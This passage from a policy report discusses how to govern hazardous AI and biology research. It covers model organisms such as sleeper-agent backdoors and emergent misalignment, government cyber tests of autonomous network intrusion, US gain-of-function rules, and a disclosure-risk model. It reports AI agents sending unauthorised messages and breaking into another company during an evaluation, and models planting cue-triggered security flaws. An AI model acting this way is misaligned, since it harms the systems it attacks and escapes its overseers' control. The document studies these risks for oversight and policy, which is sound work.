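This is a strong argument for keeping some work at the policy level, but it leaves out the risk from ordinary training. The agents sent their first unauthorised messages in May, during ordinary training, before the evaluation that led to the break-in. A company that stopped dangerous tests but went on training similar models would keep much of the risk and lose its means of measuring it. The July incidents are therefore as much a reason not to build such models, or at least not to connect them to anything, as a reason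 not to test them.

The test conditions made the model's behavior worse. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise computer systems during such a test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public product. But a test with every safeguard in place can't show what the model would do for someone who had removed them.

### Building models to misbehave

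Some researchers go further and deliberately give a model a bad property, such as a hidden goal or a tendency to deceive. They call the result a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists use to study disease. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models that normally wrote sound code but inserted security flaws when the prompt contained a particular cue. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Training the models against it could make them better at recognising the cue, which hid the behaviour from testers.

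The main reason to build such a model is to test detectors on it. If a developer checks a model for hidden faults and finds none, either the model is sound or the check doesn't work. The developer can only tell which by running the check on a model with a known fault. In late 2025 AISI used an auditing game, in which one team plants a fault and another looks for it, to evaluate ten ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform on tests. OpenAI got its test material by accident, from the July incident. It ran its improved monitors on the incident's records and found that they worked. A model built deliberately in a sealed environment might have provided similar material earlier and without a victim.

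Critics can fairly reply that researchers who plant a fault and then find it have learned little about whether such faults arise by themselves. Hubinger and colleagues showed that safety training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour, but their experiment gives little evidence of how often a model would acquire one in normal training. The same techniques would also help a saboteur hide a fault in somebody else's model.

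Researchers also can't be sure of producing only the fault they planned. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began to give hostile answers on unrelated subjects, including claims that AI should enslave humans. This result is a reason for caution, but it also supports doing the research, since a company could unknowingly make the same mistake with a product that millions of people use.

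The danger probably depends less on the planted property than on what the model can do and what it can reach. A small model with a hidden but harmless quirk would hardly be worth stealing. OpenAI's prototype was far more dangerous, even though nobody had designed it to misbehave, because it was highly capable and its isolation failed. There is a good case for small, isolated model organisms with easily recognised faults. The case for corrupting one of the most capable models is much weaker, and anyone who proposes it should have to show that they could not answer the question with a smaller model.

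### Safer substitutes

Researchers can often replace a dangerous experiment with a milder one, but each substitute leaves out part of what they want to know.

Harmless proxy tasks, such as work on a stand-in virus, leave out much of the real work. Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and divided the work into separate tasks, so participants did not have to obtain supplies, set up a laboratory or complete a whole project. Passing every task would not have shown that a participant could make a dangerous virus alone. The screen-based study was even safer, but its results poorly predicted what novices could do by hand.

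With AI agents, the usual proxy is a simulation. After its July incident, AISI ran simulated versions of the situation and found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. Simulations protect bystanders, but an agent may behave differently if it detects that the setting is artificial. Even after running them, AISI could not tell to what extent the agents in the original incident had mistaken the real internet for part of a fictional test.

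Small or older models are cheaper to study and do less damage if something goes wrong. They are useful for learning how a fault arises or whether a detector works at all, but they are poor evidence of what the best models can do. In *Sleeper Agents*, the planted behaviour was most persistent in the largest models, so a study of small ones alone would have made safety training look more effective than it was. AISI found in July 2026 that two recent models with freely downloadable weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A university that studies only models it can download is therefore likely to be some months behind, and in a few months models can go from always failing a test to always passing it.

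Expert elicitation, the structured collection of specialists' estimates, creates no laboratory hazard. Before the laboratory trial, subject experts and practised forecasters predicted that 12% of novices would finish the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Both figures were far too high. Cell culture, however, was easier for beginners than the researchers had expected. In cybersecurity, AISI's early estimates of progress were too low. Because these errors go both ways, policymakers can't correct for them by adjusting every estimate in the same direction. Elicitation is still useful for deciding which experiments are worth their risk, and it is the only option where the experiment itself would be indefensible.

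Governments can also run dangerous tests themselves and publish the result without the method. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had beaten AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help. In April, AISI had reported that the best model completed an attack on a small, weakly defended network in only three of ten attempts. The builders of that earlier network had planted a way in, while Zero Energy had no planted way in and tested whether a model could find its own.

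AISI spent five months building the network with a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

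A minister can act on those facts without knowing how the models got in. An attacker learns that the attack is possible and cheap, which is an idea hazard, but a success rate doesn't tell them how to carry it out. AISI also published a longer technical report, so the protection depends on what that report contains as well as on the announcement.

The test does not show that a member of the public could do the same to a real company. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. AISI had tested only OpenAI's models on this network, though it expects to test other companies' models later. Outsiders without access to the network can't repeat the test, so they have to trust AISI's account of both the test and the error.

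Results like these are also stronger evidence of danger than of safety. Twelve successes in twelve attempts show that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a hardened network under those conditions. Repeated failures would have shown much less, because AISI has found that models solve harder tasks when given more computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, yet it had already taken part in an intrusion into Hugging Face.

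## Review before an experiment begins

A research proposal is much easier to change than a finished experiment. Before the work starts, a reviewer can ask for a weaker organism, a smaller AI model or a computer with no outside connection, and if the reviewer rejects the proposal, there are no results to guard. But the reviewer has to predict the danger, usually from a description written by someone seeking funding for the work.

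Biologists have the longest experience of reviewing experiments before they begin. In 1974 scientists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They then held the Asilomar conference to assess the risks and concluded that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines, as Atanda and colleagues recount. The US government has since made review a condition of federal funding for some hazardous biology.

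### US rules since 2012

The current line of policies began in March 2012, during a dispute over experiments that altered avian influenza. The first policy required federal agencies to check the work they funded for "dual use research of concern", meaning research that someone could easily misapply to cause serious harm. A 2014 policy required similar checks by universities and other research institutions. Both applied only to 15 listed pathogens and toxins. In 2017 the White House added guidance on funding experiments that might make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic.

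In 2023 the US government's biosecurity advisory board found that existing US policies covered only a small fraction of the relevant research, according to Atanda and colleagues. A 2024 policy was due to replace them on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump issued Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older policies still applied in the meantime.

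The replacement policy took more than 14 months. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that funders suspended 40 projects that might count as dangerous while they waited, about half of them on tuberculosis. The White House approved the new policy on 20 July 2026. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, then announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the flagged projects would stay paused until it had set its own detailed requirements.

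### What the 2026 policy prohibits

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or enhanced properties, and much of it is harmless. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for the "dangerous" kind. Research with a biological agent is dangerous under this policy if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences" and also seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

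1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life;
2. disrupting useful immunity to the agent or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it;
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
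6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Much ordinary biology could fall under these headings, so whether the definition covers an experiment depends largely on the condition about consequences. Those consequences include serious harm to public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment, and the definition expressly allows for an information hazard. A reviewer could therefore reject an experiment because of what others would learn from it, even if the organism could never escape.

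The ban is also not absolute, because a footnote requires reviewers to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. Scientists who disagree about the benefits may therefore also disagree about whether the ban applies.

"Potential" dangerous gain-of-function research is a category below the prohibited one, and agencies may fund it once a review has confirmed that it isn't prohibited. Research falls into this category if relevant experts would expect one of the outcomes with "a non-trivial likelihood". A result that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. The policy also bars funding for research in countries of concern, or abroad by institutions or people of concern, and requires a check on oversight before agencies fund risky work in other countries.

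### From proposal to decision

The lead researcher first judges whether the project might be dangerous and has to confirm that judgement in writing. If it might be, the researcher and a committee at the same institution analyse its risks and benefits before applying for funding. The committee has at least five qualified members who have no conflict of interest. An official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate.

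The funding agency then does its own check. If it wants to support a project in the "potential" category, the researcher and the committee write a fuller assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it does not produce a prohibited outcome. A single government-wide body, whose members include specialists in biology, medicine, security and ethics, reviews both documents. It has 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 in a declared emergency or for urgent national security work, and the agency makes the final decision.

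The "independent third-party review body" should be more detached than an agency reviewing projects it favours. But it is less independent than its official name implies, because the funding agencies set it up and some of its members are government officials.

Researchers have to keep assessing the work after it starts, and the committee checks each approved project at least once a year. If the risk increases, the researcher must stop work and report the change. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they have 24 hours to tell the institution and the funder. This provision suits biology well because experiments can produce dangerous results that nobody intended. The mousepox researchers, for example, did not set out to defeat a vaccine.

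A researcher or institution that commits a violation can lose its current federal funding and be barred from new life sciences funding for up to five years. Institutions must also accept that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, so false statements could make them liable under the law on defrauding the government. A scientist who honestly fails to recognise an unexpected danger can lose funding too. This gives scientists a reason to report doubtful cases, but also to avoid any subject where they arise.

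The text is less clear than the official overview, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, suggests when it presents all this as "a single, clear standard". It permits "potential" research after review, but elsewhere says that the required safety plan is not a plan for carrying out such research. In one place it gives agencies 120 days to issue their guidance, and in another it gives them 180. According to Huxiu, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control of this research, thinks the policy could turn out too loose or too strict in practice.

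### The exemption for computation

The 2024 *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* had only voluntary guidance for biological research done entirely on computers. Similarly, the 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it designs "novel forms of biological agents", unless it involves an entity of concern. The ordinary rules apply once a researcher proposes to make the designed organism.

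There are good reasons to require review before the physical experiment rather than at the design stage. A design on a computer can't infect anyone, and most designs don't work. In 2025 a team at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, built about 300 of them and found 16 that worked. Laboratories also have safety committees, and inspectors can examine their materials and records, while design software runs on computers all over the world. Much of that software is useful for making vaccines and drugs, so a broad ban would stop a lot of uncontroversial work.

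A rule that covers only physical experiments would miss designs made on a computer, which can reach other people who may build them without a federal grant or a reviewer. Such a rule would have allowed the work in which a drug-discovery model proposed toxic compounds, because nobody made the compounds. It is also hard to see why a policy that counts information hazards from a laboratory should permit them from a computer.

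AI makes the gap more serious because software can do more of the design and the designs are more likely to work. The White House has promised a group to monitor AI in biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes no new limit on AI research. Nextgov also reports that technology executives and scientists signed an open letter asking Congress to require suppliers to screen online orders for synthetic DNA and keep records of them. Screening would check a design when someone tries to turn it into an organism, whether or not they have a federal grant.

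With such screening in place, exempting most computational work from review seems a reasonable default. The exemption is harder to defend for software built specifically to make pathogens more harmful, because the finished tool is dangerous if other people obtain it, even before anyone orders DNA.

### Lists of agents and tests of outcomes

*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) points out that earlier frameworks relied on a limited list of pathogens. A list is easy to apply. A scientist can look up a virus in a minute, two universities will get the same answer, and an auditor can check it later.

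A list of agents can miss an experiment that makes a harmless organism dangerous. The mousepox virus was not among the 15 agents in the 2012 policy, so a reviewer using that list would have had no reason to examine the project. Under the 2026 policy, a reviewer would have an obvious reason to ask about the second outcome, defeating a vaccine. The answer would depend on whom the reviewer asked, because the result surprised the researchers but colleagues at the same institution thought it predictable.

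Outcome tests can also be too broad. Tuberculosis was not on the old list either. It spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so critics quoted by Huxiu doubt that the paused projects belong with research that could start a pandemic. But studying how the bacterium becomes resistant to a drug may require working with resistant strains, which looks like the third outcome. Whether the project is "dangerous" then depends entirely on the vague condition about consequences.

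Funders could use both a short list that would trigger review automatically and a test of outcomes for everything else, with published examples of what is exempt. The examples matter most because they would let a tuberculosis researcher find out whether a project is exempt before spending months on an application.

### Hazards in preprints

Review of proposals depends on someone noticing the hazard early. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for hazards in biology papers that were already public. They collected 52,713 papers posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a website where biologists share work before journals review it. They searched these for the names of dangerous agents and related terms, and kept 2,361 (4.5%). They then had the AI model GPT-4.1 read the titles and abstracts of the newest 1,000.

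The model scored each paper three times, from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, and the researchers flagged any paper that averaged at least 3 on any criterion. They flagged 232, or 23.2% of the papers scored, all of which a keyword search had already selected. If the same rate held for all 2,361 papers the search found, flagged papers would make up about 1% of the original collection.

Sharma and colleagues did not compare these flags with human experts' judgements, so nobody knows how many are mistakes. They tested two control groups of 500 papers, one from biology papers that the keyword search had rejected and one from a general preprint server, and both scored close to zero on average. This shows that the model can distinguish a paper about a dangerous virus from an unrelated one, which is much easier than judging whether a paper about a dangerous virus is itself dangerous.

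Repeated runs of GPT-4.1 agreed well enough for tentative conclusions on only eight criteria, and met the stricter standard for reliable conclusions on none. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was lowest on the two criteria closest to operational detail: routes for obtaining an agent (0.33) and details relevant to weapons (0.40). A second AI model gave the same 1,000 papers an average score about one-sixth as high, so the 23.2% figure probably depends heavily on the choice of model.

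The study therefore supports only the conclusion that potentially sensitive biology appears regularly in public abstracts. It doesn't show that project review failed, because the researchers did not check which projects had been reviewed. One flagged paper studied how a bat coronavirus could spread to people, and a reviewer might have approved that work for good public health reasons. The search also began with a list of known agents, so it would tend to miss dangers from organisms not on the list.

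Sharma and colleagues suggest that authors declare sensitive content when they post a paper, and that university safety committees use automated screening to decide which proposals experts should read first. Automated screening seems sensible even with an unreliable model, as long as a low score doesn't exempt a project from review. The researchers' release of the scored papers is more questionable. They recognise that others could misuse their tools for surveillance or to suppress legitimate research, but an attacker could also use the scores to choose which papers to read.

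### What an equivalent for AI would cover

AI research could not copy biology's exemption for computational work, because AI experiments are themselves computational. Reviewers would have to decide which experiments need review on some other basis, most sensibly what a system might be able to do and what it could access.

The nearest equivalent of the seven outcomes would be a short list of abilities, such as breaking into well-defended networks unaided, giving novices substantial help with weapons, or evading monitoring and shutdown. A project would need review if it aimed to produce one of these abilities or ran a substantial risk of doing so. A test that gave a highly capable model internet access or switched off its safeguards would also need review. Desk studies, and experiments on small models with harmless quirks, could go ahead without filing a form.

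The duty to stop and report in biology research would also suit AI research. If OpenAI's staff had been required to halt the cyber evaluation after the June security alert and tell an outside reviewer within 24 hours, the break-in at Hugging Face might not have happened. An annual check would be too infrequent, though, because models now improve a great deal in a year.

Review is harder to organise for AI research than for biology. The US government can impose conditions on biologists because it funds much of their work, but companies fund most research on the leading AI models, so mandatory review would need a law. Dangerous behaviour can also appear during ordinary training, as it did at OpenAI in May, so reviewing only projects labelled as hazardous would miss it.

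The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop companies from building superintelligence, makes a similar point about a US Senate bill to set up government testing of advanced AI. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI's governance team calls the bill a great first step but wants companies to disclose their plans before training begins and before they use a system internally. Such disclosure would be closer to biology's review of proposals than testing the finished model would be.

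### Voluntary assessment and outright bans

The RAND framework by Atanda and colleagues is the mildest alternative and does not forbid any class of research. Project teams assess their own work before, during and after a project, an independent reviewer checks their judgement, and in rare cases the organisation stops the work. The framework also covers policy analysis, because it deals with dangerous information rather than dangerous experiments. Atanda and colleagues admit that self-regulation can fall short, and an organisation faces no penalty if it never adopts the framework.

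Some campaigners want governments to prohibit whole classes of AI research instead. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department has safety rules. Employees of several AI companies endorsed the bill, but it has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

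*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of Sanders and Casar's bill, defines the forbidden systems in two ways. The first definition covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who developed such a system could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could be dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

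The ban is on developing and deploying systems, so writing about them would remain legal. Experimental safety research might be banned, because the summary mentions no exemption for it and the sponsors' first announcement also included systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" in the ban. A researcher who trained a small model to resist shutdown, in order to test a way of detecting such resistance, would need to know whether the ban applied.

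In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published a draft international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Most policy analysis, such as forecasts and legal studies, does neither and would remain unrestricted. The ban would cover some work that sounds harmless, such as a method of training large models on scattered ordinary computers, because inspectors who track large collections of chips could no longer find the training. Some safety techniques would be hard to classify because they also make models more capable.

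### Overbreadth, displacement and enforcement

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The words "match or exceed" make this a serious problem, since leading models already beat human experts on many tests and a prosecutor would have to decide how many tasks make a "broad range". Supporters can answer that a ban has to apply before a system becomes dangerous, and that companies would otherwise stop one small modification short of the line. That is a good argument for some margin of safety, but developers still wouldn't know where the line is. The second definition fits the stated danger better, though it would be hard to test for safely.

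The same objection applies to biology. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the 2026 policy's broad categories would hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's chief strategy officer would rather the government invested in safer facilities and training. The policy does expressly permit essential medical products and has a fast route for emergencies. These provisions help with a vaccine that is already in development, but less with basic research whose medical use nobody can yet demonstrate.

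Prohibited work may also move abroad. A commenter on *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, a blog post about an earlier proposal, argues that a domestic ban on gain-of-function research sends it to other countries. The commenter gives no evidence of how much research has moved, but the worry is reasonable. Sharma and colleagues count fewer than 25 countries with formal oversight of dual-use biology. Under its policy, the US can withhold its own funding from foreign laboratories, but it cannot stop other governments from funding them.

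Work on the most advanced AI is probably harder to move abroad because it needs many specialised chips, which governments can try to track. Sanders and Casar would use export controls and international agreements for this purpose, while MIRI would build verification into the agreement itself. Neither approach works well once a dangerous model exists, because its weights are easier to move across a border than a laboratory is.

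An unenforceable ban mainly restrains people who would have been careful anyway. The 2026 biology policy relies on researchers to report themselves, although the review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is safe. The policy doesn't prohibit privately funded work, and doing so would require further legislation. Research on AI algorithms is even harder to police, because a small team can test an idea on ordinary computers without telling anyone. But imperfect enforcement could still stop the largest projects, which need many staff and a lot of equipment and are hard to hide.

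Voluntary promises are also hard to enforce. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all said they would stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and accuses them of taking no meaningful steps to do so. That is too harsh on OpenAI, which paused its largest planned training run of one kind after the July break-in. But the pause came only after OpenAI's models had attacked another company, and OpenAI alone decided how long it would last.

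## Estimating whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders

Researchers who get a dangerous result have to predict what other people would do with it. Publishing it can help attackers, but it can also alert the people who would build a defence. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2019) offer a framework for judging which effect is larger. They wrote it for AI researchers in the year that OpenAI, fearing misuse, released its language model GPT-2 in stages.

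### What tips the balance

How much publication helps attackers depends on what they already know and whether they can use what they read. If they already know a finding, or would soon discover it themselves, publication gives them little and secrecy mainly keeps it from defenders. Turning a proof that an attack is possible into a real attack is far harder than running a working program. Publication therefore probably helps attackers of middling ability most, since they can follow the paper but could not have written it.

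Defenders need to find a remedy. Publication gets more people working on the problem, which helps only if the problem has a solution. The remedy then has to reach everyone at risk, and that can take much longer than inventing it. Someone who learns of a flaw in a common door lock may design a better one within a week, but the old locks still have to be replaced door by door.

Disclosing a software flaw often favours defence. Attackers can study the same program and have a fair chance of finding the flaw anyway. The maker can usually write a fix and send it to millions of computers. Publicity also puts pressure on reluctant companies to act. But attackers can use a published flaw quickly too, so security researchers usually warn the maker privately and publish later, a practice called coordinated disclosure.

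Shevlane and Dafoe found that people debating publication in AI had borrowed both concepts and conclusions from computer security, and they doubt that the conclusions apply to AI. Many harmful uses of AI don't depend on faulty code. Someone who uses a model to write convincing lies exploits people's trust, and a software update can't fix that. Other remedies would require new laws or new equipment. Shevlane and Dafoe want AI researchers to learn from several neighbouring fields and then write rules that suit AI.

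Their doubt is well founded for fraud, propaganda and biology, but less so for AI research whose results concern software. When AISI showed that two OpenAI models could break into a hardened network, the remedies were mostly familiar, such as fixing flaws faster and monitoring networks more closely.

### A simple model of exposure

Two reviewers can agree that attackers would "probably" rediscover a finding and that defenders could "eventually" fix the problem, yet disagree about whether to publish. Putting numbers on the words at least shows where they differ. The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It has four quantities:

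- M is the number of months that defenders need to put a remedy in place if the finding is public.
- a is the number of months that attackers need to turn the finding into an attack once they have it.
- R is the number of months that secrecy lasts before attackers get the finding some other way.
- d is the number of months by which secrecy delays the defence.

Exposure is the time during which attackers can use the finding but the defence is not ready. If the researchers publish, attackers and defenders start at the same moment, so exposure is M − a. If the researchers withhold the finding, attackers are ready after R + a months and defenders after M + d, so exposure is M + d − R − a. If either formula gives a negative number, exposure is zero.

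| Decision | M | a | R | d | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | 24 | 6 | – | – | 18 |
| Withhold, and the secret lasts a year | 24 | 6 | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| Withhold, and the secret lasts two months | 24 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 20 |

If exposure is positive whether or not the finding is published, withholding changes it by d − R months, where d is the delay that secrecy causes and R is how long the secret lasts. Withholding therefore helps only if R exceeds d. M (the repair time) and a (the time attackers need to act) cancel out, so a slow repair is not in itself a reason for secrecy. They matter only when exposure is near zero. If defenders would finish before attackers could act, publication creates no exposure for secrecy to reduce.

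The value of d depends mostly on whether anyone tells the defenders. If researchers keep a finding secret and warn nobody, defenders can't start work until it surfaces, so d is at least as large as R. Secrecy then helps only if nobody ever rediscovers the finding. If attackers rediscover it first and keep quiet, d is larger than R and the result is worse than publication.

A private warning lets defenders start work while the finding is still secret. In the two-month case, a warning that cut d from four months to one would reduce exposure from 20 months to 17, slightly better than publishing. But anyone who receives the warning might leak it, which would shorten R, and outsiders who could have helped don't hear of the problem. The researchers must also be able to identify the defenders, which is easier when a software company has an address for such reports than when the defenders are the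 potential victims of a persuasive chatbot.

The model assumes that uncertain quantities are known, that all attackers are equally capable, that every month of exposure is equally harmful and that the defence arrives everywhere on the same day. Treating attackers as equally capable makes publication look better than it is, because rediscovery by one intelligence service is usually less dangerous than publication to every criminal. Holding the attackers' preparation time (*a*) constant makes secrecy look better than it is. If AI tools halved that time to three months during the year of secrecy, exposure would be 10 months instead of 7.

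Uncertainty about R matters most in practice. Suppose that d is four months, and that R is equally likely to be one month or twelve. Withholding then gives 21 months of exposure if R is one month and 10 if it is twelve, an average of 15.5. Publication gives 18 months, so withholding is better on average but has an even chance of increasing exposure. Someone who cares more about avoiding the worst outcome than about the average might reasonably publish.

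### How quickly attackers use a published flaw

Software security has by far the best data on these quantities. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 severe flaws that attackers began exploiting in the third quarter of 2026. The average gap between disclosure and exploitation was three days, and 71% of the exploitation started within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Attackers could use 34 of the flaws without logging in or tricking a user.

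In the first half of 2026, the median time from a flaw's publication in the standard public catalogue to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025, according to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* by Garrity (2026), a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. This is much longer than Rapid7's figure. Garrity counted all 495 flaws newly known to be exploited, whatever their age or severity, which probably explains much of the difference.

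Both figures leave out the flaws that nobody attacked, which are the great majority. The number of newly exploited flaws in Garrity's count was only 1.4% of the number of flaws published in the same six months. So for a typical flaw, a is so long that exposure never begins, but for the few that attackers want, a may be only days. A researcher who can tell which kind they have found can therefore estimate a better than they could from the averages alone.

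AI has not yet caused a surge in exploitation. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in earlier years, although the number of published flaws had grown by 45% in six months. They had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that AI helped to find, or 1.3%. Rapid7 found that AI played an operational role in 8% of the threat reports it tracked, and people still chose the targets.

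These counts include only attacks that somebody noticed, and they may soon be out of date. Analysts at the credit rating agency Moody's see high computing costs and restricted access to the best models as the main barriers to fully autonomous attacks, and they expect both to be temporary (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*).

### How quickly defenders repair one

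Moody's also found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days to patch others. US government guidance is to patch within three days in the most urgent cases. If attackers need three days and a typical organisation needs 87, the organisation is exposed for about 12 weeks. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different sets of flaws and the Moody's data date from February 2026.

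Before anyone can install a patch, someone has to check the suspected flaw and write the fix. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, has produced unusually detailed records of this stage. Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to search for flaws. It also searches open-source software, reports flaws privately to the maintainers, who are often volunteers, and keeps a public ledger of progress.

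*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes Garrity's review of the ledger as of 2 November. Anthropic's models had found 37,966 suspected flaws, of which 7,349 were in the ledger. Removing duplicates and withdrawn entries left 5,276. The ledger listed 217 of these as fixed, 4,866 as with maintainers and 193 as waiting for Anthropic to report them. The article says the 4,866 are "almost 13%" of the remaining entries, but they make up 92%.

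Garrity's figure of 217 fixes is probably too low. Anthropic's own dashboard (2026) lists 629 flaws with a released fix, out of 5,087 reported to 680 projects. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German comparison of the two counts, explains that the larger number includes every fix the maintainers released, whether or not they had replied to Anthropic. Garrity counted only entries with the status "fixed".

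The choice of count also changes the trend. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) finds only 15 new fixes between early September and November. Anthropic's broader measure rose to 629 from the 421 that VulnCheck had noted in September. Both companies have a commercial interest, but the broader measure is more relevant here because a fix protects people even if it isn't recorded in the ledger.

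Even so, about seven in eight reported flaws had no fix. Many of the reports were only weeks old, so the share of flaws with a fix should rise. But Anthropic also warns that users may not have installed the fixes that exist.

Human attention is the main constraint. In October Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for every report. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Nineteen of the first 34 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still awaited a verdict.

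Outside security firms had confirmed 94.2% of the Glasswing findings they reviewed, so curl's experience suggests that such checks matter a great deal, although one project is a small sample. Every false report takes time a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw, which lengthens M for everything else in the queue. According to Cornelißen, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public since 26 October, because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

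Private warnings seem to work better for companies with enough staff to act on them. Anthropic says one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. The ledger leaves out repairs that partners make to their own products, so it understates the effect of early notice. d may be close to zero for a company like Oracle, but an overworked volunteer may leave a private report unread for months when a public one might have attracted help.

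### How long a secret lasts

R is the hardest quantity to estimate, because attackers who rediscover a flaw rarely announce it. Garrity's count of exploited flaws provides some indirect evidence. In the first half of 2026, 23.4% of them showed signs of exploitation on or before the day the public catalogue listed them, so secrecy had already failed in those cases or had never existed.

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, measures the average time between a patch's release and the first exploitation of the flaw it fixes. That time fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The recent figures are negative because many attacks began before a patch existed. The average mixes attackers who found a flaw themselves with attackers who read about one, so it is a poor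 measure of how fast published methods spread. It does suggest that attackers often get to the most valuable flaws first.

AI shortens R by giving many people the same tools for finding bugs. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, complained of "different people finding the same things with the same tools", in a message reproduced by GamingOnLinux (2026). Tom's Hardware explains that the researchers were sending their reports to a private list, where they could not see each other's submissions. Maintainers then spent their time telling people about fixes that were already weeks old. Torvalds called AI-detected bugs "pretty much by definition not secret". In the model, R was close to zero and private handling was adding to d.

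Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a match with another of Anthropic's own findings, so Garrity is wrong to treat the duplicates in Anthropic's ledger as further evidence that other people find the same flaws. VulnCheck has a better example. The security company AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw.

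Torvalds's rule fits flaws that anyone can find with a public model. It fits less well when only an unreleased model can find the flaw, because most attackers must then wait for a comparable model. Freely downloadable models lag closed ones by four to seven months (AISI's earlier estimate was six to ten), which is a reasonable first guess at R for such a finding, though a state or a rival company could find the flaw sooner. Four months of secrecy would be useful if defenders were told on the first day, but would achieve little if the report spent those months waiting for review. Secrecy can also end sooner. Google's quantum circuits for breaking cryptography, for example, stayed secret for only about two months.

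### Marginal risk

Sometimes attackers already have an equivalent of the finding, so R is zero from the start. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that anyone who warns about the release of a model's weights should assess the marginal risk, which is the harm beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. For example, a model that explains how to write a fraudulent email adds little risk when competent criminals can already write one.

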